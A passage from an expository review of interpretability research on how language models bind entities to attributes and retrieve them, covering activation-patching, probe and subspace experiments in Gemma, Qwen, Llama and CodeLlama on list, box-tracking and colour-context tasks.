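| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea |

If the patch moves the order signal, "second", the model should answer "jam". If it moves the lexical signal, "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it moves the reflexive signal, a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

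They patched the whole residual vector at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. This separates the signals by their effects but doesn't show which subspace holds each one. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on ten tasks.

The order signal dominated at the ends of a 20-group list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. The reflexive signal mattered most when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical signal mattered most when the answer was the last, as the direction of attention would suggest.

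Attention-blocking experiments in Gemma 2-2B support this account. In prompts where the answer came first in its group, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the item named in the question from attending to its own earlier mention and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%, which makes sense if the earlier mention holds the pointer. In prompts where the model could use the lexical signal, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked the named item's attention to every item in the list. The name in the question is itself the lexical signal, so the model does not have to fetch it from the list.

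They then fitted a formula for the logit of the item in group i:

logit(i) = w × N(i; i_P, σ²) + (lexical weight if i = i_L) + (reflexive weight if i = i_R)

The order, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on that group's position in the list. The lexical and reflexive signals each raise the logit of only the group they point to, by an amount that depends on its position.

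On held-out combinations of groups, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma 2-2B's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. A model that put all the probability on the group indicated by the order signal scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group equal probability. Much of that failure comes from assuming that the order signal is precise. With the bell curve and no other signal, the similarity was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for.

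Earlier studies may have used lists too short to show the problem. Order predicts the answer well with two or three groups, but its effect in the middle of the list weakens steadily as the list grows to 20. Dai and colleagues' seven-object prompts may show the start of this weakening. In the three box-task examples they print, the model missed the predicted object in three of 18 steps, twice on the fourth object of seven, but three chosen examples are too few to establish a pattern.

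Long stretches of text between the groups also blur the order signal. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

In an ordinary prompt, the three signals all point to the same answer, but the patches deliberately make them disagree. A weak order signal therefore doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of middle questions wrong. When the researchers made the order signal agree with the stronger of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer they agreed on. Order is most likely to decide the answer in short lists, at the ends of long ones, and when the other signals have nothing to match. In that last case, the model relies on order alone, and its answers scatter around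 the right place.

### How training affects binding

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to find out when binding IDs develop. Each prompt lists two pairs and then repeats one of the names. For example, given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should output "tall". The actual training data used arbitrary tokens with new pairs in each prompt, so the model couldn't memorise the answers.

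For the intervention, they averaged the residual stream at the final name over prompts that asked about the first pair, and separately over prompts that asked about the second. They then subtracted one average and added the other. They estimated the averages from half of the names and tested on the other half. The flip rate, the share of prompts on which the model switched to the other pair's answer, was 100% in a model with the same design as GPT-2 Small.

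The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary tested. It also fell to 44% when each token appeared only as a name or only as an attribute during training. In such experiments, Li and Webb measure flips on prompts that reverse the tokens' roles, so some of the drop may come from the model failing at the task itself.

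They saw the same pattern on the ABA and ABB tasks, where they swapped the average activations for the two rules. The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. When models with a vocabulary of 100 first became accurate, the flip rate was 5% for those trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten. Models trained on small vocabularies first learned to solve the task without the abstract signal, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training.

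Patching whole head outputs showed which heads the transformer uses for each part of the binding task. One test used source prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and base prompts such as "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". Both have the answer "friendly", but patching in a head that carries "first pair" should make the base run answer "tall". Heads 3 and 6 in layer 0 had the main effect. A second test swapped the attributes and left the names in place, to find heads that carry the attribute itself. These were spread over layers 2 to 6, and head 7 in layer 5 had the strongest effect. This small model therefore uses mostly separate heads for order and content, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small carry both.

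A network with only MLP layers and no attention also reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. It received the whole prompt at once, so it didn't need to move information between tokens. Data variety seems to matter more than architecture here. But the flip rate shows only that the average difference can control the answer, and Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the MLP network works. Because the task has only two pairs, the "ID" could again be an order signal.

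### Pointers to places in an image

When an image contains a red square and a blue circle, a vision-language model also has to keep "red" with "square", but the objects have no order of mention. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses the object's location instead. The model first works out where the object to be described is, then retrieves the features at that location.

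They patched whole head outputs at the last token of an incomplete caption, which described one of two objects and left the other for the model to describe. In the first test, the source image showed the same two objects with their places swapped. The caption was the same, so without patching both runs should describe the same remaining object, but in different locations. Patching a head that carries location should therefore make the base run describe the object already in the caption, and heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. In a second test, the source image had a different object in the same location, and heads in layers 21 to 27 carried its colour into the base run.

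Assouel and colleagues then edited keys, using images with four objects. For each pair of locations, they computed the average difference between the keys of the image patches there, then added it at one object and subtracted it at the other. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the other's colour 93% to 99% of the time if the edit was made in layers 21 to 28, but much less often if it was made in earlier layers or in all layers at once. Feng and Steinhardt used the same method to swap binding IDs, but their swap changed order instead of location.

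*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) follows such a location pointer from the question to the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The model answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The base and source runs use different images and questions, so that the output letter shows whether the model copied the source's answer, its requested shape, its arrangement of shapes or its chosen location.

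The first patches replaced the whole residual vector at the colon just before the answer. Patches up to layer 20 had almost no effect. In layers 23 to 29, patching made the model give the letter in the base image at the location from the source run, so the colon held a pointer to a panel. From layer 30, the model gave the source run's answer.

To find out where the pointer came from, they patched groups of heads. They ranked all 1,152 heads on one set of prompt pairs, chose the size of each group on a second, and measured the results on 500 others:

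| What they patched | Token | Predicted letter in the base image | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 "binding heads" | Shape in the question | At the source run's location | 85.9% |
| Queries of 8 heads | Shape in the question | Inside the shape requested in the source run | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | Shape in the question | Where the base run's shape is in the source image | 83.1% |
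| Values read by 16 "relay heads" | Colon | At the source run's location | 87.5% |
| Queries of 32 "gaze heads" | Colon | At the source run's location | 74.0% |

The queries carry what to look for, and the keys carry where each shape is. The binding heads combine the two into a pointer while the model is still processing the question. The relay heads move the pointer to the colon, and the gaze heads use it to read the letter. Patching random heads from the same layers instead of the binding or gaze heads almost never produced the predicted answer. The pointer acts through the gaze heads' queries. When the researchers patched the binding heads but held those queries at their base-run values, the model kept its original answer 98.4% of the time.

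When several panels match the question, the model lists their letters from left to right and must track its progress. It could do this with a count of answers, a set of finished panels, or the last panel reached. To test these possibilities, Gandikota and colleagues copied the whole residual vector from a comma in a source run that had listed panels 2 and 4 to the colon of a base run that had listed nothing and whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the vector carried a count of two, the model should name the letter in panel 3, the third match. If it carried the set of finished panels, the model should choose panel 1, the first unfinished match. If it carried the last panel reached, the model should choose panel 6, the next match after panel 4. In layers 13 to 18, the model mostly named the letter in panel 3. By layer 20, it named the one in panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The comma therefore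 carries a count in the earlier layers and a location in the later ones.

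## How an object's identity reaches the answer

An order signal can specify the second object on a list, but the model has to output a word, so at some point it must convert "second object" into "peach". Tang and colleagues looked for this step in the box task by using one pair of prompts to search for both the order signal and the word.

To find out when CodeLlama-13B determines what a box contains, they first trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For objects mentioned in the prompt, probes for whether the object was in Box 1 were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Probes for which of the seven boxes held each object were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The last token therefore holds the contents of the box named in the query, but not a record of every box.

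Earlier tokens don't seem to hold a running record either. At the box number in each instruction, probes for that box's current contents found only 29% of the objects present, compared with 63% at the last token. The model seems to collect the objects only once it reaches the question.

### Four groups of heads

Tang and colleagues then used path patching on prompts where the box being asked about holds one object from the opening description and another from a later instruction, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In the source prompts, they replaced every object with a new one. They worked backwards from the answer, searching once for heads that affect the description object and once for heads that affect the "put" object. They labelled the groups of heads A to D, following *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, an earlier study of the box task without such instructions. The table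 lists the groups in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Where it acts | What it does | Heads for description object | Heads for "put" object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Earlier mention of the box number, early layers | Binds the object to the box and supplies the object's order signal | 10 | 21 |
| C | Box number in the question, middle layers | Attends to the earlier mention and copies the order signal | 25 | 40 |
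| B | Last token, middle layers | Attends to the box number in the question and brings the order signal to the last token | 26 | 20 |
| A | Last token, late layers | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 45 | 37 |

These counts depend on a cutoff. Tang and colleagues ranked the heads by effect and stopped at the bend in the curve. In Gemma-2-2B, the same rule gave a "put" circuit too small to reproduce the model's performance, so they added heads until the circuit reached 90% of the full model's accuracy.

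The two CodeLlama circuits share a fair number of heads in groups A and B, but few in C and D. To test whether the different heads have the same function, the researchers kept only one circuit active by replacing the output of all other heads with averages, then swapped in one group from the other circuit. Swapping group D preserved accuracy best. CodeLlama therefore binds description objects and "put" objects with mostly different heads, but the later groups can use the output of either set.

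The circuits explain only the first object that the model names. CodeLlama started with a correct object on 91% of these prompts but gave the complete contents on only about 19%. When it left objects out, it had usually listed only those from the description or the instruction. The patching experiments used only prompts where the first word was correct.

### Two readings of one patch

To find out what reaches the last token, Tang and colleagues used prompts with two "put" instructions. Here are the relevant parts of their example:

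| | First in description | Second in description | First "put" | Second "put" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | apple, Box 1 | jade, Box 2 | map, Box 3 | photo, Box 1 |
| Source | cake, Box 3 | orange, Box 1 | pear, Box 1 | pin, Box 3 |

Both prompts ask about Box 1. Without a patch, the correct objects are "apple" and "photo" in the base run, and "orange" and "pear" in the source run.

In the source prompt, the correct objects are the second one in the description and the first one "put". If the patch moves the order signals, the base run should favour "jade" and "map", which are in the same positions in the base prompt's lists. If the patch moves the identity signals, the base run should favour "orange" and "pear". As with "apple" in the invented box prompts, copying the source run's finished answer can't produce "jade" or "map".

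The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. They copied the whole vector first, then looked for a smaller subspace:

1. They cached 500 activations at the last token, from prompts that had a description but no instructions.
2. They used PCA to turn these activations into a list of candidate directions.
3. They trained a mask to select directions, with a penalty on the number selected. One mask had "jade" as its target and another had "map". They used separate sets of 100 examples for training and validation.
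4. They tested each mask on both objects.
5. They repeated the search with "orange" and "pear" as the targets.

The two circuits appear to store their order signals in similar subspaces. The order masks trained on "jade" and "map" each worked about as well for the other object as for their own, and came close to the effect of copying the whole vector. The two masks also selected many of the same directions around layers 15 to 25. The identity masks gave the same pattern, with high overlap around layers 30 to 40.

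The list of candidate directions could have made overlap more likely. PCA on 500 activations finds at most 499 directions with any variance, while CodeLlama's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. None of the cached prompts contained a "put" instruction, so the list might have missed directions that only "put" prompts use. But the "put" mask did nearly as well as the whole vector, so the candidates probably included most of what that circuit needed. The test on the other object is also better evidence than the overlap, because it measures the subspace's effect on the answer.

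### Why the late patches are harder to interpret

The middle-layer result is convincing. After group B acts, the last token holds something that selects "jade" from the base prompt, and the description and "put" circuits store it in much the same subspace.

Tang and colleagues likewise conclude that, in the late layers, group A uses similar subspaces for both kinds of object. But their subspace patches replaced parts of the residual stream, not the activations of group A's heads. If the source run's residual stream already contains the answer "orange" by layer 35 of CodeLlama-13B's 40 layers, copying it there will carry over that answer, no matter which heads or MLPs wrote it.

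The overlap between the late subspaces doesn't rule this out. The model uses a single matrix to convert the final vector into logits, so every answer must end up in a form that this matrix can convert into the right logits. Two circuits that share no heads could therefore have overlapping identity subspaces near the end of the model.

A patch on the z vectors of group A's heads would distinguish these cases. A researcher could take the heads that belong to group A in both circuits, join their z vectors at the last token, find an identity subspace there, and copy the values in that subspace from the source run. All other heads and MLPs at the last token would keep their base-run outputs. The logit for "orange" should rise sharply if group A carries the word, but barely change if other components supply it, even though the late residual-stream patch produces "orange".

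Two further patches would make the result easier to interpret:

- Copy the queries of the same heads instead of z. The heads should then look for the second object in the description, so the model should answer "jade". If the queries give "jade" and z gives "orange", these heads are where the order signal turns into a word.
- Copy the identity subspace of z from a source prompt that still has the apple in Box 1 but lists it second. The answer should stay "apple". If it changes to "jade", the supposed identity subspace also carries order.

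CodeLlama's heads have 128 dimensions each, so the 45 group A heads for the description object have 5,760 in total, 640 more than the residual stream. Joining all of them would therefore bring back the problem of disconnected directions. Using only the heads that matter most would reduce this risk.

The paper also leaves two details of the mask method unclear. It prints the loss as

loss = logit of the predicted answer + λ × (sum of the mask values)

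Minimising this would make the predicted answer less likely, while maximising it would favour larger masks. Neither matches the method's purpose, so the logit should probably have a minus sign.

The second detail affects the results more. Tang and colleagues write that they zeroed the unselected subspaces during evaluation. They may mean that they zeroed only the change in those subspaces, leaving them at their base values, which is an ordinary subspace patch. Taken literally, though, their description means they removed everything outside the selected subspace. In the earlier two-number example, the first reading gives (1.5, 2.5) and the second gives (2, 2). In the late layers, the second reading could erase much of the base run's support for "apple", so "orange" would face less competition. Anyone who reuses the method should check both details in the released code.

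### Removing an object from a box

Patching works less well for instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The correct response is to leave out "jar", so a successful patch doesn't produce any particular word. Many natural source prompts also describe impossible events, such as removing an object that isn't there.

Tang and colleagues tried moving a removal signal by its order. Even when they replaced the residual stream across the whole "remove" phrase, the model gave the predicted answer only about 15% of the time.

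Erasing information worked better. The researchers trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. The probes worked at both the object word and the box number in the "remove" phrase, and were more accurate at the box number. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used from the residual stream at each of these tokens, one layer at a time.

Erasing them at the object word in early layers made the model name the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number had no such effect, although the probes had been more accurate there. The model seems to use a tag that marks an object as removed without specifying the box. Tang and colleagues call this global removal.

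The original dataset can't reveal this shortcut, because each object is in only one box. The researchers therefore wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations where the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
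| The instructions remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, the question is about Box 3, and erasing the tag at the best layer restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures. In the third, it restored the object in 24% of CodeLlama's failures and 50% of Llama's, but Llama failed on only about three prompts.

Global removal therefore predicts many of the errors, but not all of the behaviour. Llama almost always handled the peach correctly, so a later "put" can override the tag. In CodeLlama, a "remove" instruction lowered an object's rank more when it named the box in question, which suggests that the model also has some box-specific information.

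### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different change. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt swaps the contents of R and S, then ends with a question about what is in Box R. The model could update its record of both boxes at the swap, or keep the original record and look up Box S when it reaches the question.

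Their patching experiments in Gemma 2 9B, which replaced residual-stream vectors one token and layer at a time, support the second account. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from where the word first appeared, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence to the colon after "Answer". Patching the full stop after the swap mainly affected answers about the one box in the question. Patching the colon had a larger and more consistent effect across all three boxes.

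Path patching then identified 38 of the model's 672 heads. With the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages, the model still ranked the correct object above the other two on 89% of prompts, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. However, the correct object's average lead in logits fell from 8.87 to 2.76, so the other heads contribute a lot to the lead even if they rarely change which object ranks first.

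Oh and Demberg also used two source prompts that would suit the missing test of CodeLlama's late heads. In the base prompt, the correct answer is "sock", the second object. The pointer source lists Box S first and uses new objects, so its answer is "egg", the first object. The content source keeps the original box order but replaces "sock" with "egg". For each group of heads, they copied the attention weights at the colon and measured changes in logits.

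| Heads patched in Gemma 2 9B | Pointer source: change for "rabbit" | Content source: change for "egg" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that follow the pointer | +6.79 | +0.26 |
| Heads that retrieve the answer | +2.17 | −0.29 |

"Rabbit" is the first object in the base prompt, so its large increase is good evidence that the pointer heads control where the model attends. The "egg" result is less informative because attention weights contain no words and the base prompt doesn't mention an egg, so the heads have no "egg" to copy. Patching z from the content source would be a real test of content, because z includes the information the heads copied from the word "egg".

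The researchers then steered the pointer heads' queries and keys with differences in means, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding IDs. For example, they changed a query for the second pair so that it should match the first. Below, "attention" is the change in the log ratio of attention to the new pair over the original pair, and "answer" is the change in the new object's logit relative to the original object's.

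| What they changed | Gemma 2 9B: attention | Gemma 2 9B: answer | Llama 3.1 8B: attention | Llama 3.1 8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Keys at boxes | 1.92 | 0.04 | 1.59 | −0.02 |
| Keys at objects | 2.25 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 2.70 |
| Keys at both | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Query and keys at both | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

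In Gemma, changing the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14. Changing the query and keys together largely cancelled the effect, as expected if the head attends to keys that match its query. Changing only the box keys shifted attention but did not change the answer, presumably because the heads need to attend to the object.

In Llama, changing the query had no more effect than a random direction, so the results support a signal in the keys but not a match between the query and the keys. The effects were also weak in Gemma 3 12B, where changing the query raised the attention measure by only 0.26. The same overall strategy may work differently in each model.

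### Fetching a colour from one of two contexts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested a similar separation between choosing a value and storing it. Their prompts give one object two colours, so the model has to track which colour belongs to which context. For example, a prompt might say that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then end with "Consider the cup."

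They used DAS on the residual stream at the final mention of the object, after layer 34 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers. The goal was to make the model give the painting's colour. On held-out prompts, the success rates were as follows:

| Subspace | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| One direction from a difference in means | 58.3% |
| One direction from DAS | 88.3% |
| Two dimensions from DAS | 96.7% |
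| Four dimensions from DAS | 100% |

The random result is surprisingly high, since an ordinary patch along one random direction should barely change an activation with 2,048 dimensions. Steele and colleagues attribute it to the size of their edit, which lets the painting's colour leak through any direction. Therefore, only the improvement over 58% is evidence for the learned subspace.

With so few layers left, this patch could have carried over a colour the model had already computed, like the late patches in CodeLlama. Steele and colleagues checked this by giving the source painting a different colour from the base painting. The model usually switched to the base painting's colour, and the source colour appeared at most 13% of the time. The subspace therefore mostly selects a context and doesn't carry the colour itself. An identity patch should give the opposite result.

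The same kind of subspace also worked on types of context it wasn't trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight-dimensional subspaces trained on one type of context, such as a hypothetical, changed the answer 81% to 85% of the time when applied to others, such as beliefs and past events. Random subspaces of the same size changed it 28% to 38% of the time.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct seems to store the values of past and present beliefs in a shared format at the colour word. A subspace there that controlled what someone used to believe kept at least 90% of its effect when the researchers applied it to what that person believes now, while random subspaces had almost no effect. At the question, the subspaces that selected the past and present beliefs didn't transfer to each other at all. This resembles the box task, where one set of signals determines where the model looks and another determines which word it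 returns.

Steele and colleagues also claim that when the model needs an object's colour, it rereads the colour from its original mention instead of keeping a copy at the object's later mention. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes mainly from probes. In prompts with two objects, probes at one object's final mention read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, by 7 percentage points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia. The difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

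If the model rereads the colour, we should expect the later mention of the object to store it poorly, but poor storage there doesn't show where the answer comes from. A direct test would replace the activation at the original colour word and freeze the later mention. If the answer changes, the model must be getting the colour by a route that bypasses the later mention. Oh and Demberg came closer to this test when they patched the activation at the original mention of "sock" and measured the effect on the answer.

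A subspace that controls which colour the model reports may not control how the model uses that colour. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the recipient. A subspace trained to change the recipient also did so every time, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. These figures come from a single training run. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.
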